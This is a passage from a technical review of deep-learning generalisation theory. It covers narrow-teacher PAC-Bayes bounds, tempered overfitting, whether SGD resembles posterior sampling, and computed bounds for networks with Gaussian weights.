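A similar formula holds for convolutional networks, with channels in place of units and an extra factor for the number of weights in a filter. Buzaglo and colleagues expect the argument to extend to the attention layers used in language models, if the student has surplus attention heads and no layer normalisation.

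### A worked case with 784 inputs

A two-class task with the dimensions of MNIST has 60,000 training examples and 784 inputs. If the teacher has 10 hidden units and the student has 1,000, with four levels per parameter, the formula fixes 7,840 weights into the copied units, 2,000 scales and biases in the hidden layer, and 12 parameters at the output. These 9,852 parameters contribute ln 4 nats each, for a total of about 13,700 nats, or 0.23 per training example. Counting all 787,002 of the student's parameters would give 1.09 million nats, or 18 per example.

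The table repeats the calculation for other student widths. The last column is the teacher-mass bound on the risk at 95% confidence.

| Student's hidden units | Parameters | All parameters, nats per example | Narrow-teacher formula, nats per example | Limit on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7,872 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 18.2% |
| 100 | 78,702 | 1.8 | 0.19 | 18.6% |
| 1,000 | 787,002 | 18 | 0.23 | 22.8% |
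| 10,000 | 7,870,002 | 182 | 0.64 | 64.4% |

Each additional hidden unit adds 2.8 nats under the formula, compared with 1,091 nats if we count all its parameters. The bound still grows linearly with the width, and it passes 50%, the error rate of a coin toss, at about 6,900 hidden units. So above the teacher's width, this bound never improves as the student gets wider. A student narrower than the teacher can have a worse bound than a wider one. With five hidden units, for example, it may be unable to compute the teacher's function at all, in which case p̃ is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

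The formula is an upper limit on ln(1/p̃), and some of its growth comes from the proof. For example, the proof counts only settings in which the first ten units are the copies, although any ten units in any order would work. Counting all these arrangements lowers the limit by about 69 nats at a width of 1,000, or only 0.5%. Other settings may compute the teacher's function too, so the true value could grow more slowly than the formula.

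With one hidden layer and one output, the scale parameters don't help, because setting a surplus unit's only outgoing weight to zero is enough to switch it off. The formula for ordinary networks, which have no scales, gives a limit of 20.5%, compared with 22.8% with scales. The scales become useful with a second hidden layer. If both hidden layers have 10 units in the teacher and 1,000 in the student, the scales lower the limit from 43.6% to 27.6%.

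A learner that searched for the narrowest consistent network would avoid the linear growth, and its bound would stay close to the 18.2% in the first row however wide a network it was allowed to use. At a width of 1,000, the bound for random sampling is therefore less than five percentage points higher than the bound for this search. Searching for the network with the fewest non-zero weights also gives a bound that doesn't depend on the student's width, but that bound has to account for the weights' positions, as in McAllester's sparse example.

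### What has to be true of the task

The 22.8% figure assumes that some ten-unit teacher labels every example correctly. Nobody has shown that one exists for real handwritten digits. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that no network has achieved zero test error even on MNIST, so the size of a perfect teacher is unknown.

The theorem requires only that a teacher exists, even if nobody can find it, whereas compression bounds require a short description of the trained network. However, nobody can evaluate the narrow-teacher bound on real data without knowing the teacher's size.

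Buzaglo and colleagues therefore took the ImageNet test errors of two standard convolutional networks, about 30% for ResNet-18 and 25% for ResNet-50, and calculated how small the teacher would have to be for the bound to match them, assuming two-bit weights. For ResNet-18, the teacher could have only an eighth of the channels in each layer, or about 241,000 parameters. For ResNet-50, it could have only a twentieth, or about 159,000 parameters. Networks of this size can compute complicated functions, so the requirement isn't absurd, but nobody knows whether such teachers exist. Even if one exists, training a small network directly might fail to find it. The calculation is only a rough guide, because the theorem covers two classes and ImageNet has 1,000.

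A narrow teacher can be a severe restriction in a fully connected network. With ten hidden units, the teacher's output depends on only ten weighted sums of the 784 pixels, so an image can change in 774 independent directions without affecting its label. The restriction is less severe in convolutional networks, because a colour image has only three input channels.

Low precision also accounts for much of the bound's small size. With 16-bit parameters and the same widths, the formula gives about 109,000 nats, or 1.8 per example, and the bound is vacuous. Two-bit weights can be realistic, since some trained image classifiers lose less than half a percentage point of accuracy with them, but the theorem also requires the weights to be sampled from the four values that two bits allow.

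If all the conditions hold, consistent networks with a risk well above the limit are extremely rare. In the worked case, the probability of drawing one with a risk above 25% is at most e^(−1,342).

### Continuous weights and the margin

With continuous weights, an exact copy of the teacher generally has probability zero under the prior. The proof must instead use the prior mass of the consistent set, which can be positive because a student can fit a finite training set without matching the teacher everywhere.

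Buzaglo and colleagues worked this out for networks with one hidden layer, no biases and the leaky ReLU activation function, which is made of two straight lines that meet at zero. The prior gives each unit's incoming weights a uniformly random direction, and does the same for the output weights. Each hidden unit of the teacher divides the input space in two with a flat boundary. Suppose every training input lies at an angle of more than α from all these boundaries. A student unit that points within α of a teacher unit's direction then puts every training input on the same side as the teacher does. In d₀ dimensions, the probability of this is roughly (sin α)^(d₀), so the complexity is approximately

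d*₁ d₀ ln(1/sin α) + d₁ ln(1/sin γ),

where γ is an angle that also depends on the margin at the teacher's output. The first term has the same form as before, with ln(1/sin α) in place of ln Q.

With a margin of 14.5 degrees, each continuous weight would add as much to the bound as a weight with four levels, but margins this wide are unlikely in practice. For Gaussian inputs, the smallest margin shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(n d₀ d*₁). In the worked case, a margin that small adds about 20 nats per weight, which makes the bound vacuous. In simulations with Gaussian data, Buzaglo and colleagues found margins close to the limits of numerical precision, so the bound for continuous weights was no better than the one for discrete weights.

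### Noisy labels and tempered overfitting

A narrow teacher can't fit randomly flipped labels, so a student that fits them has to contain a copy of the teacher and a part that memorises the flips. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, calculated how this affects posterior sampling. Their networks have binary inputs, weights of 0 or 1, and units that output 1 if their input exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise.

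Suppose each label flips independently with probability ε*. As the training set grows, the expected error of a randomly drawn consistent network on new noisy labels approaches 2ε*(1−ε*), provided the network has far fewer units than there are examples. With 10% noise, this is 18%, compared with 10% for the best possible predictor. The network then disagrees with the true labelling on 10% of new objects, which matches the noise rate in the training labels. Harel and colleagues call this tempered overfitting, following a classification by Mallinar and colleagues in which overfitting is benign if the error approaches the best possible value and catastrophic if it is close to that of random guessing.

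The proof depends on memorising in few bits which labels have flipped. Listing the flips among n labels takes about nH(ε*) bits, where H(ε*) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability ε*. At 10% noise, H(ε*) is 0.47. Harel and colleagues construct a network that stores this list in about that many one-bit weights. Two further layers combine its output with the teacher's, and surplus units are switched off by setting their scales to zero. The prior mass of the consistent set is therefore at least about 2^(−nH(ε*)), apart from a factor that depends on the number of units.

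This is enough to limit the risk even if the flips depend on the object. The single-draw bound for zero training error limits −n ln(1−R) to about ln(1/p), where R is the risk of the drawn network and p is the mass of the consistent set. Substituting the estimate of p limits R to about 1 − 2^(−H(ε*)), which is 28% at 10% noise.

For independent flips, the mistake-counting argument of Haussler, Kearns and Schapire helps to explain why the error settles at 2ε*(1−ε*). Each new label removes some of the surviving prior mass. If a sampled network disagrees with the true labelling on some object with probability q, the noisy label for that object costs an average of

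ε* ln(1/q) + (1−ε*) ln(1/(1−q))

nats. This cost is lowest when q = ε*, where it equals H(ε*) bits. The memorising network shows that the total cost of n labels is not much more than nH(ε*) bits, so q has to be close to ε* most of the time. A network that disagreed with the true labelling much less often would be surprised too much by the flipped labels, and the total would be too high.

A learner that always picks the network with the fewest weights has the same limit of 2ε*(1−ε*). Both learners do worse than the version of Guess and Check that stops before fitting the noise, because that version's risk can approach ε*. *Deep lifts* also credits Dziugaite and Roy (2025) with adapting the proof by Buzaglo and colleagues to networks that are drawn from a Gibbs-type distribution and don't have to fit every label.

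The result is sensitive to the precision of the weights. With Q levels per weight, the limit for arbitrary noise becomes 1 − Q^(−H(ε*)), because the construction still stores only one bit in each weight, while specifying each weight now takes log₂ Q bits of prior mass. With four levels, the limit is 48% at 10% noise, and above about 11% noise it exceeds the 50% error of random guessing. A more efficient construction could lower the limit.

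The theorem also requires sizes far from practical ones. It needs at least 16 layers, each wider than about n^(3/4), and its error term grows with the number of units divided by n. For 60,000 examples, n^(3/4) is about 3,800, so 15 hidden layers would have some 57,500 units, almost one per example, and the error term would not be small. The number of examples must also be much larger than the square of the number of inputs, which is about 615,000 for 784 inputs.

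### Exactly zero error from a finite sample

The review of earlier work in *Deep lifts* (2026) found no proof that covered deep networks with continuous weights, or label noise in a general setting. For noise-free regression, however, Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, had treated deep networks with continuous weights. They proved that a network drawn at random from those that fit the data exactly has zero error on new data, with probability 1, once

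n ≥ (number of parameters) − (dimension of the set of correct settings) + 1.

A parameter setting is correct if it computes the teacher's function everywhere. The proof compares the dimensions of the sets of correct and wrong settings. Each training example gives an equation that the parameters must satisfy, and each new equation lowers the dimension of the set of wrong settings that still fit the data by at least one. Correct settings satisfy every equation, so the dimension of their set never falls. Once the set of wrong settings has the lower dimension, it has zero volume compared with the set of correct ones, like a curve on a surface, so a random draw from the settings that still fit misses it.

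The function abx is again a small example, now with real-valued weights. If the true function is 3x, the correct settings satisfy ab = 3. They form a curve of dimension 1, so the threshold is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2 examples. With a product of 50 weights, the correct settings have dimension 49, so the threshold is still 50 − 49 + 1 = 2.

The same thing happens in deep linear networks, which have no activation function. The threshold is at most the number of the teacher's parameters plus one, whatever the size of the student, so a wider network has the same guarantee as a narrower one. A linear function of 784 inputs has 785 parameters, so 786 examples are enough for a deep linear student with any number of layers, as long as each hidden layer has at least 784 units.

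With an activation function, the threshold is Σ d*_l(d_(l−1) + 1) + 1. This is one more than the number of parameters that the quantised theorem fixes in an ordinary network, so it also grows linearly with the student's width. For 784 inputs, 10 teacher units and 1,000 student units, the threshold is 8,852 examples. The quantised bound would need about 1.2 million examples to guarantee an error of at most 1%.

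The difference comes from the labels. In noise-free regression, each label is an exact real number that gives an exact equation. A binary label carries at most one bit, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. The proof also requires continuously distributed inputs and activation functions with convergent power series, such as the hyperbolic tangent.

No computer can draw exact fits from a continuous set, so Yoshida and colleagues also considered settings within a small distance r of an exact fit. Above the threshold, the error is at most proportional to r², except with a probability that shrinks in proportion to r. They don't bound the constant in that probability, which depends on the relative volumes of the wrong and correct settings. If the wrong settings had a million times the volume, r would have to be far below a millionth for the guarantee to be informative.

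They tested the threshold on deep linear networks with two, four and six layers. For each training set size, they used Guess and Check to draw 1,000 networks with a training loss below 0.01. The test losses were consistent with the theoretical threshold at all three depths, although they did not reach zero because the fits were only approximate.

A second experiment used LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST. Guess and Check was too slow, so the team trained 2,000 networks for each sample size with Adam, a variant of gradient descent, and estimated the dimension of the correct settings from 30,000 networks trained on the full dataset. The results were again consistent with the threshold, and a gradient-free search method gave similar results. This evidence is weaker than that from the linear experiment, because the dimension is hard to estimate from so few points in a space with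 tens of thousands of dimensions. Underestimating it would raise the threshold and make the test easier to pass.

Even when most of the posterior lies on good solutions, an algorithm may not find them. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (*Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, 2025) used an approximate theory for large networks to calculate the best achievable error of a two-layer student network learning from a teacher of the same width. They found a sudden transition when the number of examples is comparable to the number of weights. Before the transition, the student learns only certain combinations of the teacher's weights and improves slowly. Afterwards, its units align with the teacher's and the error falls faster, but practical algorithms may have difficulty reaching these solutions.

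## Does gradient descent behave like posterior sampling?

The narrow-teacher theorem limits the error of a network drawn at random from those that fit the data, but in practice people train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it. The PAC-Bayes theorem also covers the distribution of networks that SGD produces from random starting weights, but nobody knows how far that distribution is from the prior. A guarantee based on teacher mass therefore applies to a trained network only if training picks among the fitting networks roughly as posterior sampling does. Buzaglo and colleagues motivated their theorem with small-scale experiments that seemed to show that it does. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang prove a similar guarantee for continuous weights, but they note that a learner that draws uniformly from the fitting networks "cannot be feasibly implemented".

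### How close the match has to be

SGD can match posterior sampling very roughly and still have a similar risk bound. In the teacher-mass proof, the probability of a bad draw is at most e^(−εn)/p̃. If, for every training set, SGD is at most C times as likely as posterior sampling to end at a bad predictor, then its probability of doing so is at most C·e^(−εn)/p̃, which adds ln C to the complexity term. With 10,000 examples, C = 1,000 raises the risk bound by 0.07 percentage points, and C = 10⁴³ raises it by one percentage point.

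If SGD has lower risk than posterior sampling, the guarantee still holds, but it can't explain the difference, because a valid upper bound on the risk of sampled networks can't be lower than their actual risk.

No experiment can measure C directly, because posterior sampling almost never draws a bad predictor when the bound is small. Researchers have instead compared the functions or test accuracies that gradient descent and posterior sampling usually produce.

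Theory gave an early reason to expect SGD to behave somewhat like posterior sampling. SGD estimates each step from a few examples, so its path is noisy. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out that if this noise were equally strong in every direction and constant throughout training, SGD would sample from a Gibbs posterior, as gradient descent with added noise approximately does.

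### Which functions training reaches

In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that random weights are far more likely to give a network a simple function than a complicated one. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) tested whether trained networks show the same preference.

In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They repeated the training a million times on the same 10,000 images, with different starting weights, and stopped each run as soon as the network classified every image correctly. They then recorded how each trained network labelled 100 test images, and treated each of the roughly 10³⁰ possible labellings as a different function.

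For comparison, they drew a million functions from an approximate posterior, because they couldn't sample the network's own. The approximation used a Gaussian process, the distribution over functions that a random network approaches as its layers become infinitely wide.

The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. Their frequencies typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. About 2.3% of the SGD runs ended at functions that never appeared in the posterior sample.

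The results were similar for convolutional networks on images of clothing, for a recurrent network on film reviews, and for several variants of SGD. On a radar dataset with 301 training examples, the average error was 4.59% for the trained networks and 5.41% for the Gaussian process.

The agreement is less surprising than the figure of 10³⁰ makes it seem. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so a function's frequency is roughly the product of separate frequencies for each image. Two methods that tend to misclassify the same few images will therefore give similar frequencies to many functions. Agreement still isn't guaranteed. The neural tangent kernel, a standard approximation to gradient descent in infinitely wide networks, had a similar average error of 1.69%, but its samples missed functions that made up about a third of the SGD runs.

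The sampled posterior also differs from the one in the teacher-mass theorem. In the main experiment, the team treated the labels as the numbers −1 and 1 and conditioned the Gaussian process on outputs close to them. The theorem's posterior requires only that each output has the right sign, so for a label of 1 it would allow an output barely above zero. The team also approximated this second kind of posterior and found a strong correlation with trained networks, though weaker than in the main experiment.

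### Drawing networks until one fits

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) sampled real networks by Guess and Check and reported test accuracy comparable to SGD's. They proposed the "volume hypothesis", that networks which generalise well take up most of the volume of weight space that fits the data.

The slides for their talk, *Loss landscape is all you need*, describe experiments with LeNet, a network with over 10,000 parameters, on two-class tasks with between 2 and 32 training images. The same network could also fit the training images while getting 10,000 test images wrong, so fitting them did not guarantee good test results. The team compared sampled and trained networks only when they had similar training losses after rescaling the weights. The team acknowledges in the slides that SGD would do "much much better" without this matching, because most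 sampled networks have higher losses.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the similarity to the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used for SGD. They generated 2,000 LeNet networks with SGD and 2,000 by random sampling, all of which fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When every weight started at a uniformly random value between −1 and 1, as in the earlier experiment, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for random sampling. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%.

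Large weights produce large outputs, so the training loss becomes tiny soon after the network classifies every training image correctly. The gradients then almost vanish, and SGD stops improving the network while some images are still close to the boundary between the classes. The scale of the weights doesn't affect random sampling, because multiplying a layer of this network by a positive number leaves its classifications unchanged. Peleg and Hein also ran SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found, which already fitted the training data, and test accuracy improved in almost every case.

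They then varied the size of the networks. Each comparison used 100 networks per method and four training sets, with up to 32 digits or 24 colour photographs. Widening the networks clearly improved the accuracy of those trained with SGD, but the accuracy of sampled networks and the probability that a random network fitted the data both stayed about the same.

That probability is p, the prior mass of the consistent set, and the bound for posterior sampling depends on ln(1/p). The experiment therefore directly supports the idea that a wider network can have the same bound as a narrower one. But trained networks improved with width while p stayed the same, so the bound does not explain the improvement. Peleg and Hein attribute it to SGD, which left a larger margin between the images and the class boundary as the width grew.

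Adding layers lowered p and made the sampled networks less accurate. SGD's accuracy stayed the same or fell. Peleg and Hein attribute this effect to the architecture, though they limit the claim to small training sets. The pattern also may not hold for other models. In matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network, Guess and Check provably generalises worse as width grows and better as depth grows.

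### From 30 to 600 examples

Guess and Check can't go much beyond these sizes. Coin tosses would correctly label a two-class training set of 32 images about once in 4.3 billion attempts, and ten classes would make this far harder. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) reached 600 images in ten classes by estimating volumes instead of drawing random networks until one fits.

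They used small convolutional networks with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either −1 or 1. They ran the Wang–Landau algorithm, which takes a random walk through the weight settings by flipping a few weights at a time. It estimates how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, and raises the estimate for a combination whenever the walk visits it. The walk tends to avoid combinations with high estimates, so it also reaches rare ones. When it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are approximately proportional to the true numbers. The longest run took 645 hours.

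The table shows the results for their base network. The sampling column gives the most common test accuracy among settings that fit every training image. The last column gives the error rate of sampling divided by that of gradient descent, which here used the whole training set at each step.

| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap, points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
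| MNIST digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent over sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows. The gap does narrow in percentage points, but both methods also make fewer errors, which leaves less room for a gap. Between 30 and 600 training images, the ratio of error rates rose on the digits and fell on the clothing images for all three networks tested. Most of the narrowing happened below 300 images. Between 300 and 600, the gap between sampling and small-batch SGD widened in three of the six cases.

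Doubling the hidden units from 64 to 128 raised the accuracy of sampled networks by 1 to 2 points in most cases. This is a small gain, but Peleg and Hein had found almost none.

Pakman and colleagues wanted to reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, which used larger training sets and a sampling method from molecular dynamics. According to Pakman and colleagues, that study found that typical low-loss networks often generalised as well as or better than carefully trained ones, although in one example this advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) had reported much higher test accuracy for typical sampled states of a small network than for trained ones.

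Training-set size may explain part of the disagreement, but the studies also differ in other ways. Nobody has tested one network across the range from sizes where SGD generalises better to sizes where sampling does equally well.

| Study | Task | Training examples | What was sampled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mingard and colleagues | Two classes | 301 to 45,000 | Gaussian process, infinite width | Mostly the same functions as training |
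| Chiang and colleagues | Two classes | 2 to 32 | LeNet, uniform weights | Similar accuracy at matched loss |
| Peleg and Hein | Two classes | Up to 32 | Three architectures, uniform weights | SGD better, especially when wide |
| Pakman and colleagues | Ten classes | 30 to 600 | Weights of −1 or 1 | Gradient descent better, gap mostly narrowing |

On the radar data, sampling was nearly as good as training, but on the digits it made twice as many errors as training did. Both comparisons used about 300 examples, so the number of examples can't account for the difference.

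The results may also depend on the condition that a sampled network has to meet. Sampling looks best in studies that require a low loss or outputs close to fixed targets, and worst in those that require only correct labels. Chiang and colleagues also observed that, among networks with no training errors, those with lower losses generalised better. Loss can't be the whole explanation, because Peleg and Hein found that properly initialised SGD still generalised better than sampling at a similar loss, even when they stopped SGD after one pass through the data.

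The single-draw bound can allow for the stricter condition if p is defined as the prior mass of the networks that reach the required loss. This mass is smaller, so the bound is larger, even though the networks it covers may generalise better.

### The dispute over Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov et al., 2021) reports the most ambitious attempt to sample the posterior of larger networks. It used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the weights as the position of a particle moving over the loss surface and gives the particle random pushes. Given enough time, the particle visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Whether a run of practical length is enough remains an open question.

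In a post titled *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, Lucius Bushnaq argues that Izmailov and colleagues did not sample the posterior. They ran several independent chains and checked them with R-hat, a statistic that is close to 1 when the chains differ from one another about as much as each varies internally. For the networks' predictions, R-hat was below 1.1 in about 91% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 98% on film reviews. For the weights, most values were also low, but some were very large, so the chains were exploring different regions of weight space.

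Bushnaq thinks only the second test matters. Simple functions have high posterior probability because they occupy large regions of weight space. A chain that moves between regions without spending the right amount of time in each would give too much weight to small regions, whose functions he expects to generalise poorly.

His objection shows that agreement between the chains' predictions isn't enough, since all the chains could neglect the same large region. But large R-hat values for the weights don't prove that the predictions are wrong. Reordering a layer's hidden units gives distant weights that compute the same function, and a chain can ignore most of these copies without biasing its predictions. The post doesn't report how much time the chains spent in large and small regions.

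Bushnaq also describes the study as finding that sampled networks generalise worse than networks trained with SGD, but that result was for test data from a different distribution than the training data. On ordinary test data, Izmailov and colleagues reported that averaging the sampled networks' predictions beat standard training. Neither result directly tests the learner in the teacher-mass theorem, because an average over many networks isn't a single posterior draw.

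Bushnaq suspects the sampler partly on the grounds that SGD should never beat Bayesian updating. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, SGD did beat single posterior draws, and a faulty sampler can't explain this because Guess and Check samples exactly. Bayesian updating is optimal on average if the true labelling is drawn from the prior. Haussler and colleagues showed that, under this assumption, a posterior draw makes at most twice as many errors as the best possible predictor. The sampled networks had an error of 17.2%, so the best possible error would be at least 8.6%. SGD had an error of 3.7%, so the labels of real digits evidently don't behave like a typical draw from that prior.

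Later work has made sampling the whole posterior of a large network look harder. *From Global to Local* (2025) notes that existing guarantees for samplers based on noisy gradients often don't apply to networks, because many changes to the weights leave the posterior probability unchanged. It recommends sampling around one solution instead of across the whole posterior. In *Humble your Overconfident Networks* (2025), the sampler converged so slowly on larger models that the researchers started it from a network trained by SGD. These samples are useful for measuring uncertainty, but they aren't independent evidence of where posterior sampling would have ended up without the SGD start.

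*Almost Bayesian* (2025) compares SGD with a local posterior on an artificial task with two crescent-shaped classes. SGD favoured one cluster of solutions more than the posterior did. The two distributions almost agreed after the researchers reweighted the SGD results by a theoretical correction, with its strength set to 0.5. This suggests that SGD and the posterior are systematically related, but not that SGD samples from the posterior.

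Other recent papers measure volumes around trained networks. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, test whether volume is the main influence, other than the loss, on which networks gradient descent produces. They call the strongest version of this idea unrealistic. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) treats it as support for the volume hypothesis when the solutions that training finds have larger volumes around them than other candidates do. Testing for posterior sampling would require a comparison with the total volume of all the other networks that fit the training data, which is much harder to measure.

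### Random guessing around a language model

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tried random guessing on pretrained language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters by adding a small amount of Gaussian noise to every weight. The share of random changes that improved performance on a task rose steadily with model size.

A training method based on this tries thousands of random changes, keeps the best 50 and combines the resulting models' answers by vote. On models with up to 8 billion parameters, it mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement-learning methods for the same amount of training computation. Part of the gain came from better formatting of answers, as it did for some of the standard methods.

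The number of candidate changes limits this learner's complexity, whatever the size of the model. If the learner picks the best of 5,000 changes generated before it sees the task examples, the finite-class bound has a complexity term of ln 5,000, or 8.5 nats. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the generalisation gap is at most 7.6 percentage points. If the learner instead chooses 50 of the 5,000 changes to vote, the term rises to about 277 nats and the limit on the gap to 37 points. Both limits assume that pretraining did not use the task examples.

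This evidence is about fine-tuning, and the sampling distribution is centred on weights that gradient descent has already found. Gan and Isola describe good solutions as rare near untrained weights. Their experiment also compares the models' accuracies rather than the functions they compute, so fine-tuning by gradient descent could still tend to find different good models nearby than random sampling does.

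### How far the guarantee carries over

Yoshida and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was "becoming increasingly evident" that SGD behaves like uniform sampling from the networks that fit the data, citing experiments by Valle-Pérez, Mingard, Chiang and their colleagues. The later results support the weaker claim that trained networks usually generalise at least about as well as sampled ones.

This weaker claim is enough for a guarantee if it also holds for rare bad outcomes. On the even-and-odd digit task, one could add the 2.3% of SGD runs outside the posterior sample to the failure probability and allow a factor of ten, or 2.3 nats, for the rest. But the result would be an empirical estimate for one task, based on 100 test images and an infinite-width approximation, rather than a theorem about SGD.

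Even at small scale, posterior sampling does not fully explain why trained networks generalise as well as they do. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments with 600 images, sampled networks made between 1.2 and 2.2 times as many errors as those trained by gradient descent. Exact sampling has reached only about 32 images. For networks with weights of −1 and 1, estimates of the volume that fits the data have reached 600 images. At larger sizes, the closest match between sampling and gradient descent relies on Gaussian processes and two-class tasks. There seems to be no comparison of the two for language models trained from random weights. A bound for such a model therefore has to use a posterior built around the trained weights, or a description of the trained model.

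## What bounds have been computed for networks with random weights?

Researchers have computed PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with millions of parameters by replacing each trained weight with a Gaussian distribution. The predictor draws its weights from these Gaussians, and the bound depends on how far they are from the Gaussians of the prior. When the prior is chosen without using any labels, the bounds on the error of image classifiers are roughly 16% to 32%, several times the true error. Training the prior on part of the data gives bounds close to the true error, but an ordinary test-set bound is then usually tighter.

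### What each weight costs

Suppose the prior for one weight has centre m₀ and standard deviation σ, and the posterior has centre m and standard deviation s. At a particular value w, the logarithm of posterior density over prior density is

ln(σ/s) − (w − m)²/(2s²) + (w − m₀)²/(2σ²).

Now average this over draws of w from the posterior. The average of (w − m)² is s², so the middle term becomes −½. The average of (w − m₀)² is s² + (m − m₀)². The divergence for this weight is therefore

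(m − m₀)²/(2σ²) + ½( s²/σ² − 1 + ln(σ²/s²) ).

If the weights are independent under both distributions, the divergence for the whole network is the sum of these terms. This extends the earlier Gaussian formula by giving each weight its own centre and width.

A weight whose posterior equals its prior adds nothing to the divergence, so a network can have any number of weights that training leaves unchanged without raising the bound. Moving the centre of one weight's posterior by one prior standard deviation adds half a nat. Moving 100 weights by a tenth of a standard deviation each also adds half a nat, because the divergence depends on the squared distance. A wide network with many small weight changes can therefore have the same divergence as a narrow one with a few large changes.

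### Why flat regions lower the cost

The second part of the formula increases with the precision of the weights. Once s is well below σ, each further decimal digit of precision adds about 2.3 nats. The precision a weight needs depends on how quickly the training loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values.

Suppose that shifting a weight by x raises the loss by cx²/2, where c is the curvature. A Gaussian of width s then raises the average loss by cs²/2. The simplest PAC-Bayes bound is smallest when tn·r(Q) + KL(Q‖P) is smallest, which happens at s² = σ²/(1 + tncσ²). At that width, the extra training loss and the narrowing together cost

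½ ln(1 + tncσ²).

If the loss is flat in some weight, then c is zero, the posterior is as wide as the prior, and the weight contributes nothing to the bound. If tncσ² is 100, the weight contributes 2.3 nats. Weights in which the loss is nearly flat contribute little individually, but their contributions can add up. A million weights with tncσ² equal to 0.01 contribute about 5,000 nats in total.

The idea goes back to work on description length in the 1990s, when Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp, and later Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, observed that weights in a flat region need fewer digits to write down. However, a Gaussian with independent weights can capture only some kinds of flatness. If the loss stays constant only when one weight rises as another falls, each weight still needs a narrow Gaussian.

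### Dziugaite and Roy's bounds for handwritten digits

In 2001, John Langford and Rich Caruana computed PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with two hidden units. They tested how far each weight could move before the training error rose by about one percentage point, and set the width of that weight's Gaussian accordingly. This method does not work in a large network, where few weights affect the error on their own.

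Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used gradient descent to find the widths of all the Gaussians together. Their working hypothesis was that SGD finds good solutions only if they are surrounded by a large volume of solutions that are nearly as good. To their knowledge, their bounds were the first non-vacuous ones for trained networks with more parameters than training examples.

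Dziugaite and Roy (2017) trained networks to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 55,000 MNIST images. They first trained each network with ordinary SGD and placed a Gaussian around every trained weight. They then minimised a version of McAllester's bound over 200,000 steps. At each step they added random noise to the weights, measured the loss of the noisy network, and adjusted the centres and widths of the Gaussians to reduce the sum of the loss and the bound's complexity term.

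The prior was centred on the random weights from which SGD had started, and only its width depended on the labels. The width came from a list fixed in advance. A union bound accounts for this choice and adds only about 12 nats at the width where the optimisation began. The final results use the tighter kl form of the bound, with the training error estimated from 150,000 random draws of the weights, and hold with 96.5% confidence.

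| Hidden layers | Parameters | KL, nats | KL per parameter | Bound on the error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 300 units | 326,000 | 5,791 | 0.018 | 17.0% | 3.4% |
| 1 of 600 | 471,000 | 5,144 | 0.011 | 16.1% | 3.4% |
| 2 of 600 | 832,000 | 6,534 | 0.008 | 18.6% | 3.3% |
| 1 of 1,200 | 943,000 | 5,977 | 0.006 | 17.9% | 3.5% |
| 3 of 600 | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 0.007 | 20.1% | 3.2% |
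| 2 of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 0.004 | 22.3% | 3.5% |
| 1 of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 0.43 | vacuous | 50.3% |

For the network with one layer of 600 units, the logarithm of the number of possible weight settings, at 16 bits per weight, is about 5.2 million nats, a thousand times the computed divergence. The divergence grows with network size, but slowly. Going from two layers of 300 units each to two layers of 1,200 multiplies the number of parameters by 7.3 and the divergence by 1.5. Each extra layer of 600 units adds 361,000 parameters and between 1,300 and 1,400 nats. The bound gets somewhat worse as the networks grow, while the test error hardly changes.

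The bounds are also about five to seven times the test error, whereas a held-out test set of 10,000 images would have given a limit of around 3%. They apply to the noisy network, whose test error was about 3.4%, rather than the SGD network, whose error was below 2%. Dziugaite and Roy checked whether the SGD weights lay well inside the final Gaussian, and for true labels they always did. This is a weak test in so many dimensions. With 471,000 weights, nearly all draws lie about 686 standard deviations from the centre, so a point can be much closer than that and still be unlike a typical draw.

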